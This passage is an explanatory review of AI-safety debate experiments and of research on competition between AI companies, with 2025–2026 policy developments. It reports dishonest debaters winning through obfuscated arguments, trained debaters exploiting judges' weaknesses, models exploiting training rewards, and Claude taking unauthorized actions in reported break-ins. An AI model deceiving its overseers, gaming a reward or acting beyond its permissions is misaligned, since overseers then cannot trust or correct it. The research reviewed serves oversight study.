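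However, if the debaters had chosen 3-SAT, the experimenters would have given the honest role to someone defending a false statement and counted judges as right for believing it. Irving and Askell accepted that expert agreement is "only approximate truth" but thought it good enough for an experiment. A few wrong answers in the key would do little damage over many questions. The problem is more serious in training, because an AI debater may know more than the experts, as the models at OpenAI and Anthropic did that October. Training against expert opinion would then penalise the debater for telling the truth.

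### What judges have done since

OpenAI continued the trials with human debaters. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for the dishonest debater to win, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can only insist that a mistake exists, and the judge has little reason to believe this.

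Other researchers had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues recounted in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022 Parrish and others found that short debates did not make people more accurate on questions about a text they could not fully consult. In 2023 Michael and others let the debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

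Khan and others used language models as the experts in 2024. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explained in *Confirmation bias* that when judges had only a single adviser, they agreed with stronger advisers more often and became less accurate. These results support the idea that an opponent keeps a persuasive speaker honest, at least when the debaters can refer to a text that the judge has not seen.

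Two newer experiments tested people who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. They assessed 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The researchers selected the claims using six established requirements for such tests, including plausible falsehoods, reliable sources for checking and no stylistic signs of lying.

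Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. They made sure that about half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge decided only one case. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the arguments.

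| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63% to 70% | 61% to 60% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64% to 71% | 63% to 56% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62% to 69% | 59% to 64% |
| Little-known technology | 41% to 58% | 51% to 49% |

Debate helped the COVID-19 sceptics as much as everyone else, but they also improved with a single adviser, and debate's advantage among them was not statistically significant. Debate's clearest benefit was that judges were less likely to abandon right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

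The rise from 41% to 58% in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would score 50%, so judges who only lost confidence in their false beliefs would also have improved. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten points. The two groups are also harder to compare because they started at different levels.

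Irving and Askell had asked whether several judges would do better than one. Carro and colleagues found that combining people's votes, with more weight for those who felt more confident, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss their verdicts after the debate did not improve accuracy. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total, so relying on them would leave most questions unanswered.

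A person checking an AI system often sees its answer first. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and access to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

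Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions their users can.

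### Are people above the threshold?

The human experiments grouped judges by belief rather than ability, so they do not settle the threshold guess. The best evidence of the amplification that Irving and Askell feared comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either true or false general beliefs. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with false beliefs. When the models were assigned no beliefs, debate helped GPT-5.2 but cut the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3, from 72% to 48%. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI judges therefore cannot assume that debate will help.

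The debaters in the two newer experiments also hadn't been trained to beat their judges, whereas Irving and Askell asked what happens once debaters have learned to win. In recent training experiments that Carro and colleagues cite, debate improved accuracy in mathematics under a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. It is still unclear whether people could accurately judge debaters trained this way.

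### Doubts about the programme

Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that make a method look safe when it is not. No single task could meet all their requirements, so they suggested using many different tasks, although this would take longer and might miss how the problems interact. They expected training methods to change, but thought that lessons about human judgment would partly carry over because humans would not change.

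A harder problem was that future AI debaters will differ from any people or models in today's experiments. Irving and Askell considered this unavoidable, but hoped that a debate format that works better than another now would also work better later. A commenter on *[Link] OpenAI on why we need social scientists* doubted this, because advanced AI systems will have different strengths from people and the best format for one may not suit the other.

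They also admitted that people may have no consistent set of values to discover. They answered that a conversation can convince someone without assuming that such a set exists, and that a system can usually wait or ask for more discussion when people disagree. Researchers could also train judges, exclude poor ones, or keep AI systems away from questions that people judge badly. Even a failed experiment would be useful, since it would leave more time to try something else.

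Some social scientists had the more practical complaint that the paper's title suggested more jobs than the programme offered. OpenAI invited people from fields such as economics, political science and law, and planned to hire social scientists full time. But the experiments needed researchers who could run studies on people, write code and work closely with machine learning teams. One computational cognitive scientist with that background later guessed that there were at most about two such jobs a year. Another social scientist objected that the work was really cognitive science, because it left out how societies form their moral views. They also objected that averaging answers across cultures might produce values that nobody holds.

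Irving and Askell started with individuals because even one person's values are hard to learn. They expected the work to grow, and thought that training a very capable system might take tens of thousands of people making tens of millions of short judgments, with many social scientists helping to improve the quality of those judgments. By comparison, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments for their five experiments with people in 2026.

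## Getting competing AI companies to develop responsibly

Checking labels, keeping a robot within safety limits and finding good judges all take time and money, so a company that does this work may fall behind a rival that does not. Askell and colleagues asked when such competition would lead AI companies to neglect safety, and what would give them reason to cooperate. They counted development as responsible if most people would find the risks tolerable and the evidence about those risks good enough. A responsible company would test a system while building it, study its likely effects on society before release, and be willing to delay or abandon it.

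### Why ordinary incentives are weaker for AI

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought all these pressures were weaker for AI.

Buyers usually cannot tell how safe an AI system is, just as they cannot judge the software in an aeroplane. They could wait to see which systems fail, but some failures might be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every input. An overconfident company will spend too little on precautions, and a regulator with the same poor information may be too strict or too lax.

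Many of the people an AI system harms will not be the ones who bought it. If a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the defendants are harmed. Lawsuits can make a company pay for such harm, but it is difficult to blame any one company for a diffuse harm like a loss of trust in online information. The damage could also exceed what the company is worth. A company worth $10 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger one. Regulation could address harms that lawsuits don't, but in 2019 few rules were aimed at AI, and companies could move to countries with looser rules.

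### How a race lowers safety

Competition makes this worse if being first is an advantage. Suppose one company saves time by testing less. Its rivals expect to fall behind, so they test less too. If they all cut testing by the same amount, no company gains a lead and every system is more dangerous. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues thought regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from racing in this way by keeping the minimum standard high.

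The argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. An early company can tie customers to its product and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But a latecomer can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until governments have settled the rules. Some economists find that these benefits are often greater. Askell and colleagues conceded that AI might offer no first-mover advantage, in which case companies would have less reason to neglect safety. They analyzed pessimistic scenarios without predicting what would happen. They also treated companies as caring only about profit, though they did not believe this was true, and warned that describing companies this way could encourage them to act that way.

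The race needs no finish line. Companies that only want to stay ahead face the same temptation, especially when they are close together.

### A game between two companies

Askell and colleagues described the problem as a game between two companies. Each can cooperate by developing responsibly or defect by failing to do so. The numbers below are invented and represent how much one company values each outcome.

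| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | $a = 10$ | $b = 0$ |
| Company defects | $c = 8$ | $d = 4$ |

Let $p$ be the probability the company assigns to its rival cooperating. It does better on average by cooperating if

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

With these numbers the condition is $10p > 8p + 4(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate expects 6 from cooperating and 6.4 from defecting, so it defects. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 4 instead of the 10 they would each get if both cooperated.

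Each of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identified corresponds to one symbol in the inequality.

| Factor | Example | $p$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust: the company is more confident in its rival | $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 2/3, as before |
| Shared Upside: mutual cooperation is worth more | $a$ rises from 10 to 12 | 1/2 |
| Low Exposure: cooperating alone costs less | $b$ rises from 0 to 2 | 1/2 |
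| Low Advantage: exploiting a cooperative rival pays less | $c$ falls from 8 to 6 | 1/2 |
| Shared Downside: mutual defection is worse | $d$ falls from 4 to 2 | 1/2 |

A footnote in the paper swaps $b$ and $c$, but the inequality shows that cooperation becomes easier as $b$ rises and $c$ falls.

If $c$ is 12, a company does better by defecting, however confident it is that its rival will cooperate. It gets 12 instead of 10 against a cooperative rival and 4 instead of 0 against a defecting one. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the companies can escape it only by changing the payoffs. If $c$ is 8, the game is a stag hunt, in which each company would rather cooperate if it were sure the other would too, so reassurance alone can get them to cooperate.

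Real companies make such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose $c$ is 12 and the rival cooperates until the company defects once, then defects for good. Defecting gains the company 2 immediately but loses it 6 in every later round, so the company does better by cooperating if the chance of another round is always above one in four. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that a single-round game made the problem look harder than it was. However, they noted that very rapid progress would make development more like a single round, because a company that expects to pull far ahead has little reason to fear what its rivals will do next.

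### Four ways to make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues' first proposal was to correct false beliefs. A company may think it can safely ignore the risks, or that its interests conflict with its rivals' more than they do. It may also care too much about beating a rival and too little about what both could gain. Public statements of shared concern help because each company then knows the others are worried too.

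They also wanted companies to work together on research that all of them need, such as datasets for safety research, common benchmarks and defences against faked audio and video. If a safety problem has a shared solution, being careful takes each company less time, which reduces its exposure. Working together also lets each company see what the others are doing. The main obstacle is that useful research is often hard to separate from a company's product plans and private code.

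Greater openness would let outsiders check what companies say. A company could explain why it released a model, admit visitors to its laboratory or pay people to find faults. Askell and colleagues wanted some information kept private because it would help people misuse AI. They suggested that rivals open up in small steps, so that each could see whether the others reciprocated before risking much.

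Finally, governments, customers and other companies could reward AI companies that meet high standards and penalise those that do not. Rewards could include praise, sales or early access to new computing hardware, and penalties could include fines. Askell and colleagues thought effective incentives would improve all five factors at once.

An industry can also set and enforce its own standards, with mixed results. The American chemical industry did so through a programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear power industry through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. INPO has the better reputation, which Askell and colleagues suggested may be because of its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. Responsible Care had no such regulator behind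 it. This explanation fits the game, since a penalty makes defection less rewarding, but two programmes in such different industries cannot prove it.

### Antitrust and unclear promises

Competition law bars rivals from fixing prices, so a company might worry that any agreement with a competitor is illegal. Askell and colleagues answered that companies can agree on safety and still compete over everything else. Antitrust law protects competition that benefits consumers, such as a price war, whereas a race to neglect safety harms them. They still expected joint research to comply with the law and did not claim that every safety agreement would. Their answer is more convincing for an agreement to share safety tests, which takes nothing away from customers, than for an agreement to delay new models, which does, at least for a time. Yet an agreement to delay may be the kind most needed in a race.

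Companies also may not know whether a rival has kept its word. If an agreement is vague, it is unclear when the others should respond. A company can also defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the effects of spending too little on safety. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their game ignored these problems and treated cooperation as all-or-nothing, although real companies cooperate to different degrees. They meant the game to show the general structure of the problem and called for a more realistic model. They also saw value in some forgiveness, because one misunderstanding could otherwise start a cycle of distrust.

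### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, where Askell and colleagues worked, had made a commitment of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the commitment would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

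In the game, this promise reduces the leader's exposure and should increase trust, because a careful leader could take time over safety without fearing that OpenAI would use the delay to overtake it. But the promise was unclear. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not say who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, so the leader could not be certain that OpenAI would help.

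OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter clause as a safeguard against late-stage racing. In April 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published *Our principles*, which left the clause out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, because the promise remained on the Charter page after the new principles appeared. Altman (2026) also expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker than the Charter's promise, since it names no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. The change supports the paper's concern that a promise to give up a lead is hard to sustain as competition grows.

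### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies have also made some of their safety rules conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

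Anthropic went further in 2026. It had pledged to stop training once its models reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure they would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, partly because, one executive said, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, quoting Axios, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay dangerous AI only while it believed it was well ahead of its rivals.

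Both rules reduce exposure, because a company that can relax its safeguards need not accept $b$, the payoff for cooperating alone. OpenAI's clause could also discourage a rival from defecting, as retaliation does in the repeated game, because OpenAI might respond by relaxing its safeguards. Anthropic's condition gives rivals less reason to behave well, because it depends on Anthropic's lead. A careful rival that caught up would release Anthropic from its commitment just as a reckless one would.

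This is some of the strongest evidence for the paper's argument, because the executive's explanation almost exactly matches the reasoning in the game. It also shows a danger of conditional cooperation. If every company adopts such a rule, one defector or one mistaken suspicion could lower standards across the industry.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed some of its work since then. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that when the company paused its riskier training after the Claude break-ins, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. The reassigned teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their usual work. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many employees also signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate their pace. Steven Adler, a former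 OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Without such pacing, a rival cannot tell how long the restraint will last, so the slowdown does little to build trust.

In November Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

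Such a small gap makes cooperation harder, because close rivals have the most to gain from a shortcut. But if rivals can catch up within months, coming first may be worth less than the paper's argument assumes.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Other research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept this up as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants governments to consider, would postpone it by about two months. All these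 estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's restraint is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which a company with close rivals never slows down alone. It is weaker evidence that a company will accept a large loss. The delay may have cost Anthropic more than the estimates indicate, since they concern dangerous capabilities and leave out lost sales, but it did not stop the company's research.

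Amodei (2026) thinks careful companies also gain something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that almost every time, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few people had told them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, a company that cooperates alone gets better recruits, which raises $b$ and lowers its exposure. But Amodei gives no figures, and he admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, whose progress speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices.

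Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and, rather than relying on voluntary action, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. He also wants limits on how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that liability is not enough without regulation, which is close to the lesson Askell and colleagues drew from INPO. A penalty that applied to every company would reduce both what a company gains by defecting and what it loses by being careful.

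Lifland doubts that national rules would be enough. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Askell and colleagues had left problems between companies in different countries for further research.

### Acting together

Companies have found it easier to cooperate when doing so poses little risk to their competitive position. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research and share good practice. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Both steps followed the paper's advice on shared research, and the tests also followed its advice on openness. The tests could increase trust, since each company let a competitor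 look for faults in its models. But because they covered released models, they revealed less about how either company handled its most advanced unreleased systems.

In September 2026 six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Audits could increase trust by showing whether rivals keep their promises. The accord has no legal force, although the White House was considering giving it some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now it resembles Responsible Care more than INPO, and it does little to make defection less profitable. The accord supports the paper's claim that companies will join a common scheme, but it is too early to tell whether they will keep to it when doing so is expensive.

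OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on a more urgent matter that December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the findings. They were also withholding their methods and strengthening safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks. Both companies planned to move their systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

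The five factors help explain why this was possible. Both companies depend on the same internet, so the shared downside of careless disclosure was large. Publishing an attack would have brought little commercial advantage, and because the companies acted together, neither risked being the only one to keep quiet. The government already knew about the findings, which made it harder for either company to stop cooperating unnoticed. But the companies announced no pause in the research. They argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs."
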